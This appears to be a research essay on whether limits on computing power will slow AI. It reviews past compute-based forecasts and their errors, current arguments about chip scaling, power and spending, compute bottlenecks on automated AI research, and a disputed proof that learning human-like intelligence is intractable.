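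The formula for effective compute multiplies physical computing by algorithmic progress as if the two were independent. If the gain from a method depends on the size of the training run, part of what Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues count as algorithmic progress is a benefit of having more chips. The dependence seems to be only partial, since DeepSeek found large savings with fewer advanced chips than its American competitors had, though it could build on methods that others had developed with more chips. If computing stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably continue more slowly, and the figures of threefold and sixfold a year would be too high to use in a forecast.

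## What past failures can show about a new argument

Anyone who argues today that a shortage of computing power will hold AI back will probably be told that people said so before and were wrong. How fair that reply is depends on what was wrong with the earlier arguments and whether the new one has the same flaws.

The case for holding the record against new arguments is that the old ones shared a form and erred in the same direction. Dettmers estimated the computing needed to simulate a neuron, Hameroff counted proteins, and a blogger in 2008 estimated the computing that evolution had done. Each treated the computing used by a known process as roughly the least that AI would need. Cotra allowed for better methods but expected them to improve much more slowly than they did, and Astral Codex Ten notes that her smaller errors also made her forecast too late.

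There are also two reasons to expect forecasters to overstate how much computing power limits AI. They can calculate how much computing power a known method needs, but not how much an undiscovered one would, so their estimates tend to be too high. Few people pay for a technology before it works, so a forecaster who extrapolates from early spending misses the money that arrives later. Anyone making a new argument is tempted to make the same two mistakes, so the past failures are better evidence about it than a run of bad luck would be.

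### Scoring each step

The table scores five cases on the steps of the compute-ceiling argument. "Undecided" covers dates that have not passed and claims nobody can test yet.

| Case | Computing needed | Growth of computing | No much cheaper method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmers | Undecided for brains | Too slow for AI hardware, about right for HPCG | Wrong for much mathematics and software, undecided for the full human range | Undecided |
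| Hameroff | Undecided, though the brain's energy use counts against it | No forecast | Wrong for much mathematics and software, undecided for the full human range | Undecided, no date |
| Thagard | Undecided | No forecast of his own | Undecided, since he doubted only that machines would have the full human range | Undecided, no date |
| Loeb | No figure | No figure | Undecided, since he conceded that simple neurons could replace whole professions | Undecided, no date |
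| Cotra | Undecided | Close for spending and prices | Expected cheaper methods, but too slowly | Undecided, probably too late |

None of the arguments' conclusions has strictly failed. Their clearest errors concern methods that need less computing power, and these errors remove the support for a late date for AI without proving the date wrong. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* makes the same point about an early date, that a flawed argument for AI in 2010 did not mean AI could not arrive then.

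Dettmers also made a prediction that the table leaves out, and it looks good so far. He wrote in 2015 that existing deep learning would not be enough for strong AI, but that something similar would certainly be involved. He picked the right family of methods and still greatly overestimated the computing it would need to do useful intellectual work.

### Reasons to discount the record

Five cases is a very small sample, and it isn't random. Anyone who collects only arguments that AI will arrive late will mostly find errors that put its arrival too late. One of Dettmers's readers reported that Yann LeCun had put the brain at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations per second. A list of failed reassurances leaves out estimates like that because they came with no reassurance.

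A longer list would also include a success. When Moravec argued in the 1970s that AI needed a trillion operations per second, people thought he was "horribly pessimistic". He was right that the computers of the day were much too slow.

Critics also remember failures better than successes, and sometimes exaggerate them. Luke Muehlhauser found this in 2016 when he checked famous optimistic AI forecasts as part of his work for Open Philanthropy. Life magazine quoted AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky said the magazine had made the quotation up. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involved rough terrain or meeting others face to face.

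The sceptic who impressed Muehlhauser more was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report for the RAND Corporation criticised the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser judged the criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. His strong case against the methods he had examined was much weaker when applied to methods that nobody had yet invented.

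The cases are not independent either. Dettmers, Thagard and Loeb were all answering Kurzweil. When a reader, George Michaelson, asked Dettmers what would change if Kurzweil's predictions carried no weight, Dettmers replied that he was trying to replace a simplistic view with one that made more sense. But he kept Kurzweil's framework, in which the date depends on when computers match the brain's operations. If that framework was the mistake, several authors made the same mistake, and a new argument that doesn't rely on the brain may avoid it. Hameroff is an exception, because he had been counting tubulins for years before Kurzweil's essay.

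Some of the arguments are too vague to count as right or wrong. Loeb wrote that nobody can anticipate how long it will take to replicate human intelligence, so no date could prove him wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* also found that many forecasts made at least ten years ahead were too imprecise to judge.

Forecasts in the other direction have also failed, and more visibly. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, described in Muehlhauser's review, 59 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within fifty years, or by 2022. The 42 per cent who expected it to take longer were right about that (the figures are rounded). Moravec's earliest date, 1984, depended on funding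 that never came.

Early dates also fail sooner than late ones. A forecast that AI would arrive in 1978 could fail within sixteen years, while Dettmers's preferred dates, after 2080, will not pass for more than half a century. Counting only expired dates would therefore make sceptics look better than they deserve.

### Turning the record into a starting probability

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success by treating every possible success rate as equally likely at the outset, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

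chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

Suppose a critic counts Dettmers, Hameroff, the 2008 blogger and Cotra as four failures because each expected AI to need more computing power than it did. This count is harsh, since none of their conclusions has been settled. The rule then gives the next such argument a 1/6 chance of succeeding. If the four shared so many assumptions that they amount to only two independent trials, the chance is 1/4.

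| What someone counts | Successes | Trials | Chance for the next argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Four independent failures | 0 | 4 | 1/6 |
| The same four as two independent trials | 0 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Four failures and Moravec's success in the 1970s | 1 | 5 | 2/7 |

These numbers are only a starting point, because the rule is based only on the group an argument belongs to. Suppose the new argument comes with evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the argument is sound as if it is not. A chance of 1/6 is odds of 1 to 5, which the evidence raises to 10 to 5, or 67 per cent. A chance of 1/4 rises to 77 per cent. In this example the evidence matters far more than the choice between four trials and two, and nobody can judge the evidence without examining the argument. The record mainly suggests what to examine first, which is the reason for thinking that no method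 exists that needs less computing power.

It is also hard to decide which past cases to count. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) describes how people play "reference class tennis" over whether AI will kill everyone. One side observes that none of a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity. The other answers that each time a more intelligent human species appeared, it wiped out its predecessor. Similarly, a critic of a new compute-ceiling argument can count earlier ones that failed, while a defender can count exponential trends that eventually levelled off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are largely disagreements about the history and future of technological change. If so, a formula cannot settle which cases to count, because that choice is part of the dispute.

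The rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. That assumption fits badly with claims that growth in computing will stop, because no physical quantity can double forever. In another Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander imagines people who ignore warnings about a drug because doses of 100, 250 and 500 milligrams did no harm, then die after taking 1,000. He concludes that if an event will happen eventually, someone who says it may happen now has not made a failed prediction each time it doesn't.

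He was defending warnings about danger, but his reasoning also applies to some warnings that growth will end. Dettmers wrote only that growth "may slow" from around 2025, so continued growth does not refute him. The same reasoning does not defend Dettmers's dates for brain-level computing, because AI data centres reached that level in low-precision arithmetic about eleven years before the earliest of them.

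### What studies of AI forecasts found

Studies of AI forecasts in general provide a larger sample. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They expected experts to do badly, because experts judge best when they get quick feedback on tasks they repeat, and human-level AI had never arrived. The predictions varied widely, often differing by fifty years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

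Loeb had complained that authors usually set such dates so far off that they expect to be dead or retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala tested a related suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, and found little support for it. Of 55 predictions, 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

They also criticised forecasts, like Bostrom's, that predict when AI will arrive from when computers will reach some level of power. People predict steady work fairly well and new insights badly, so such a forecast is sound only if its author shows that AI needs no new insight, which many authors failed to do. The compute-ceiling argument has a similar gap, because its supporters assume that no new insight will reduce the computing power AI needs.

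Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction, blamed a misunderstanding between the two authors about the data, and pointed out that Grace could find the error because they had published it. Armstrong then recalculated the results by group.

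| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it, so the first row may not reflect better knowledge. We also can't tell from the percentages who was right. Armstrong and Sotala had noted that 15 failed predictions looked much like the rest, but by 2012 only predictions of fairly early dates could have failed.

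Muehlhauser doubted that anyone could learn much from the collection. In an edited version with 65 forecasts, he counted 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. (He gave 29 for the remainder, but the total implies 19.) The people who assembled the collection worked with an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, so they may have gathered the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Their search found only three forecasts made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain.

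Two later studies are slightly more favourable to forecasters. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions, including ones by Dreyfus and Kurzweil, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* checked AI researchers' predictions of particular milestones. It used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. Randomly shuffling the researchers' dates among the milestones gave a score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. The assessor took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. Even so, text generation and coding advanced faster than they had expected, while game playing and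 robotics advanced more slowly. Experts sometimes overestimate progress, which is a reason not to assume that AI will beat every pessimistic forecast.

### Doubt allows earlier dates too

Many people responded to Cotra's forecast by observing that her model was uncertain and carrying on as if AI were far away. Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. In 2023 he accused the economist Tyler Cowen of it, after Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of such a radical technology and that society should go ahead with it. Astral Codex Ten repeated the objection three years later in a review of Cotra's forecast, writing that "there's uncertainty on both sides".

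Suppose the arrival formula gives 2050, computing power doubles every 18 months, and the requirement could be a thousand times higher or lower than the estimate. The date would then be 2065 for the higher requirement and 2035 for the lower one. A critic who shows that the estimate is unreliable makes both dates more plausible, and needs a further argument to rule out the earlier one.

The same goes for anyone who cites the failures of the compute-ceiling argument as evidence that AGI is close. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recalls that people were saying the first aeroplane flight and the first nuclear weapons were fifty years away when each was only two years away. Others had predicted decades too early that they would arrive soon.

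## Current arguments that limits on computing will hold AI back

At least four current arguments hold that limits on computing will stop or slow AI. The older arguments were weakest where they treated the amount of computing a known method needed as the minimum for any method. Dettmers does the same in an essay from December 2025, and the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have tried to prove that such a minimum exists. The other two arguments don't depend on a minimum, because they predict only that AI will progress more slowly.

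### Dettmers on the end of better chips

Ten years after he calculated the brain's computing power, Dettmers (2025) made an argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that mostly leaves out the brain. He starts with the difficulty of moving data. A processor must fetch a number from memory before using it, and fetching takes longer the further away the memory is. Shrinking transistors speeds up calculation more than it speeds up data movement, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers says engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but its memory could not supply numbers fast enough for the chip to be useful.

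His next premise is that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. AI developers could get those resources while chips were also improving exponentially. But Dettmers thinks performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and the moves to 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. He expected better ways of connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, each further improvement in AI would cost exponentially more money, which left "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

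Dettmers is partly right about the one-off features. Going from 16 bits to 4 halved the length of each number twice, and only two more halvings remain before a number has a single bit. He knows this subject well, since much of his research was on low-precision numbers. But performance per dollar is still growing by 35 to 60 per cent a year, according to recent estimates, and one-off improvements can sustain growth for as long as engineers keep finding new ones. Dettmers thinks engineers have nearly run out, with only better memory and packaging to come. Moravec heard similar warnings in the 1970s and 1990s, which is a reason to ask for more evidence this time but doesn't show that Dettmers is wrong.

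He also compares chips with human brains, which he thinks have reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to support a larger brain in both herself and her baby. That limit comes from how much energy a body can supply, whereas a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

### Fu's reply

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Fu pointed out that large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 per cent of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. He also argued that existing models don't yet reflect what newer hardware makes possible, because developers trained them on older chips and the effects of the largest clusters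 of new chips had not yet appeared.

Fu's figure of 20 per cent for chip utilisation is below the 30 to 50 per cent that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. Raising it to 100 per cent, which is unrealistic, would give a fivefold gain. Training compute has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, so a fivefold gain equals about 15 months of growth. Better use of chips is therefore another one-off improvement of the kind Dettmers describes. The gain from newer hardware would likewise last only until models had been trained on it.

 

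The two men appeared together on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026). Fu thought AI agents had already become good enough to help write kernels, which he treated as the "final boss" of programming. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. He disclosed that month that an AI model had written more than 95 per cent of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. The two disagree much more about how far AI can go than about whether it is already useful.

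### Whether better software gets round the limit

Dettmers's own work shows how much software can do without better chips. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes improving a small, 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes reported bugs in real programs. The model began at about 0 per cent, partly because it kept misspelling function names. Matching each misspelt name to the nearest real one raised its score to 7 per cent. Ensuring it closed its commands properly brought it to 14 per cent, and further changes to 24 per cent. At the time, the much better-known GPT-4o scored 25 per cent.

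In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers warns that software could make giant data centres a liability. He observes that small Chinese companies have come close to the best models with few resources. If they can do that, limits on chips hold AI back less than he suggests.

Dettmers answers this by calling the transformer "close to physically optimal". He argues that it combines the simplest ways of processing information locally and gathering it from further away, which he considers the two things a network must do. He is repeating an old step, treating the computing power a known method needs as the minimum any method would need. The transformer's basic design may be close to optimal, but he does not derive a lower bound, and developers can change a great deal without replacing the transformer, as DeepSeek did when it cut the arithmetic for each token.

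### What happened in 2026

AI progress did not level off in 2026, though Dettmers had suggested in late 2025 that it might be reaching a plateau. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models.

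The index is weaker evidence about scaling. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less computing to train than Grok-3 did in 2025, so much of the gain probably came from better methods. That counts against Dettmers's view that little is left to improve, but it does not show that larger training runs are still worthwhile. His two-year period also does not end until December 2027.

A perfect score on the index would not refute the claim in his title either. Dettmers defines AGI as AI that can do everything people do, including physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. He expects robots to have little effect because data from the physical world costs too much to collect and many of the unsolved tasks are not worth automating. He notes that nobody has taught a robot to stitch sleeves to a T-shirt, but that there is little money in it, and that he can unload his own dishwasher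 in two minutes. These arguments are about data and demand, so AGI in his sense might fail to arrive even if computing were free.

A fair test of his claim about chips would compare them at a fixed precision, because newer chips can seem to have improved more than they have by using shorter numbers. He will have been right if the next two generations offer hardly any more 16-bit operations per dollar. To test his claim about scaling, a developer would have to train a model with about ten times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4, keep the methods the same, and see whether the model is much better.

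### Power, chips and money around 2030

A more modest argument is that computing has driven progress but its growth must slow. Each year, developers have spent about 2.5 times as much on their largest training runs as the year before. The supply of power stations, chip factories and investors' savings grows far more slowly, so spending cannot keep rising at this rate. Many forecasters expect the slowdown around 2030.

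Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would reach that level in early 2030, so the analysis suggests that growth could continue at roughly the recent rate until then.

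Power attracts most of the attention. Ho and colleagues argue in a 2025 essay, *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. One reason to agree is that developers can afford to pay a lot for electricity, because a delay leaves billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. Local opposition may be harder to overcome with money. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

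That is a small sum compared with what companies plan to spend. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. If their spending kept growing by 80 per cent a year, it would pass $2 trillion in 2028 and reach nearly $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of US GDP. Growth at that rate seems unlikely to last that long.

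Equipment makers could become an obstacle sooner. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that spending $2 trillion a year on data centres requires manufacturers to produce $2 trillion worth of parts, including copper wire, turbines and transformers. They would have to build factories that pay off only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. These manufacturers earn low margins, have lost money in earlier booms, and mostly do not share the AI companies' expectations. A developer could pay them in advance to take the risk, but that makes building quickly more expensive.

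The best reply to the worry about funding is that more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, fast enough to support the recent growth in budgets. But outside investors still finance most of the spending, so for now the loop depends on what those investors expect. The spending is already straining some of the richest companies. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

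### How much a slowdown would matter

If computing grows more slowly, the effect on AI depends on whether methods keep improving at the same rate. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold in four cases. The slower rate of improvement in methods, 1.5-fold a year, is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small training runs. They estimated 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs.

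| What happens | Physical computing, per year | Methods, per year | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | 3.6× | 3.0× | 2.9 |
| Budgets stop growing, chips still improve | 1.4× | 3.0× | 4.8 |
| The same, and methods improve more slowly | 1.4× | 1.5× | 9.3 |
| Physical computing stops growing, and methods improve more slowly | 1.0× | 1.5× | 17 |

The wait grows by about two years if only budgets stay flat, and more than triples if methods also slow down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modeled the second possibility in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their model, spending on computing also drives the discovery of better methods, so the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of computing. If computing grows half as fast, AI takes twice as long to reach any given level.

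Cunningham and colleagues describe an even more pessimistic possibility, in which a method works only once there is enough computing to use it. They write it as

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. While A is smaller than T, better methods raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T², and researchers can invent what they like without effect until they get more chips. Cunningham and colleagues present this as an extreme case. They also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected large runs. If computing stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other methods.

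A slowdown in computing growth that affected some developers more than others would provide decisive evidence. If a company's computing stayed flat for two years and it still cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, slower growth in computing would matter much less than the pessimistic rows suggest. Computing growth has not yet slowed enough for this test.

This argument does not depend on an estimate of how much computing AGI requires, so it avoids the main error of the older arguments. It is also less reassuring, because at recent rates effective compute would still grow several thousandfold between late 2026 and 2030, and whatever AI that growth made possible would arrive before the slowdown.

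### Whether AI researchers would run short of computing

Some people expect AI to speed up its own development in a "software intelligence explosion." Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it could find better methods, and the improved AI could find still better ones, even on the same chips. Critics object that researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

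Economists would ask how easily research labour can substitute for computing. A lab with more or better researchers might design smarter experiments and need fewer of them, or it might find that every idea still needs the same large test. A standard formula covers both possibilities:

research speed = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is computing, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, adding labour can raise the speed without limit, but if ρ is below zero, there is a ceiling, because the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows and leaves only the computing term. The ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 whenever there is a ceiling.

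| ρ | σ | Fastest possible research, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI used this reasoning against a software intelligence explosion. It cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, it would cap research at about six times its present speed. A sixfold speedup would still be a large change. If methods now improve threefold a year, six years of progress in one year would improve them more than 700-fold, although the pace would fall as new ideas became harder to find.

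Tom Davidson, whose earlier model of AI progress Crox reran, replied to the general objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He doubted that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually measure cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas automated researchers could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. The factory figures also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, economists tend to find that labour replaces capital more easily, because people reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson thought fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

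Davidson's strongest point is that researchers need experiments, and better methods reduce the computing each one requires. If AI becomes twice as efficient to train, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. A critic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and the number of those a lab can run stays fixed. Davidson responds that the number the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing. Methods kept improving anyway, which counts against the view that such experiments are essential.

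Davidson concluded that ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion largely unaffected. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute would at some point grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He called his numbers very tentative, and his range for ρ depends heavily on his judgement that a ceiling below about 30 times today's speed is implausible.

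### What the data from AI companies show

Four months later, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period in which computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily a company could substitute computing for researchers, the more it should have shifted towards computing.

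The estimates use 27 observations, each for one company in one year. In the first version of the model, a 1 per cent rise in the price of labour relative to computing went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in computing per employee. That gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so labour can easily replace computing and an intelligence explosion is possible. The second version instead uses the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and these experiments became more expensive as the models grew. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

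The second result depends on an especially weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, this assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Davidson thought that the number of such experiments had fallen. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with one-third. An error in the ratio would not affect the result if it were constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

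Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reached a more sceptical result by a different calculation. They assumed σ = 1, where there is no hard ceiling, and gave computing two-thirds of the weight in research. This cut the return on extra research labour about threefold, below the level needed for progress to keep accelerating.

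### A newer test of self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues avoid σ by asking how much a better model speeds up the work on its successor. Progress accelerates without extra inputs if

return on research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better methods > 1

For the first term, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Both have grown roughly threefold a year, so the term is 1. They estimate the last term at 6.5, using a scale from Epoch AI that combines the results of many tests. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, which means that each extra point on the scale would have to raise research productivity by at least that much. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

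Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026. Capability had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A twofold gain would be 4.4 per cent a point. But they also think the effect of each point has been growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

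The threshold is sensitive to the assumption that efficiency grows threefold a year, and current estimates lie on both sides of that figure. If growth in research inputs stays the same, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent with the 2.5-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the largest runs. It falls to 9.4 per cent, almost exactly the measured figure, with the sixfold growth that Ho and colleagues found, and to 7.3 per cent with a tenfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list. Research inputs have probably grown faster recently too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

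Newer theory has not settled whether limits on computing will hold AI back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could automate research, but leaves out the conditions under which a shortage of computing for training or experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion.

An experiment could settle more than another model. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of research labour, using AI for the labour to save money. If teams with ten times the labour but the same computing power progress only slightly faster, the objection is sound. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would move with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

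A shortage of computing for experiments would slow AI research but not stop it. Companies are still buying chips, so the number of experiments they can run would keep growing even without an intelligence explosion. If sceptics are right that computing limits research, their argument rules out a sudden jump in progress, but it doesn't show that progress will fall below its 2026 pace.

### The claim that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

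Van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, try to prove that no practical amount of computing would be enough. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and collect as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She has to produce a program of limited size that responds to new situations as a person might, noticeably more often than guessing would.

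Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, the computing needed in the worst case grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the situations. Doubling the amount of detail in a situation could then multiply the computing needed by an enormous factor. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody will produce human-like AI by learning from data in the foreseeable future, and that present systems only appear to be on the way to it.

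Unlike Dettmers, they recognise that claiming a minimum need for computing power requires a proof, and theirs covers even methods that nobody has invented yet. But Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, objects that it relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof concerns a learner that must cope with any pattern linking situations to behaviour, and some of those patterns are as hard to learn as a good secret code is to break. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern, and the proof does not show that it is among the hard ones.

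Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can easily be repaired. Anyone repairing it would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to say which patterns qualify, and account for the fact that every learning system finds some patterns easier than others. For example, a system suited to human language could learn it quickly and still fail on a secret code.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the broader objection that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern deterministic methods that solve every case of a problem. The point about deterministic methods does not apply here, since van Rooij and colleagues allow methods that use chance, but the point about solving every case does. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet programs have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of real cities.

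These objections show that the proof fails, but its conclusion could still be true, because nobody has proved that human behaviour is easy to learn either. A better proof would identify some property that human behaviour is known to have and show that every pattern with that property is hard to learn. Measuring how the computing needed to learn a task grows with the task's length could also help. If each doubling in length multiplies the computing by about the same factor, the computing grows only as a fixed power of the length, and developers can plan for it. If the factor keeps rising, van Rooij and colleagues may be right about the difficulty even though their proof fails.

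Their theorem is also about behaving like a person. A client who pays for an animation or a floor plan wants good work and has no reason to mind if the AI made it differently from how a person would. The Remote Labor Index likewise scores agents on the quality of their work.
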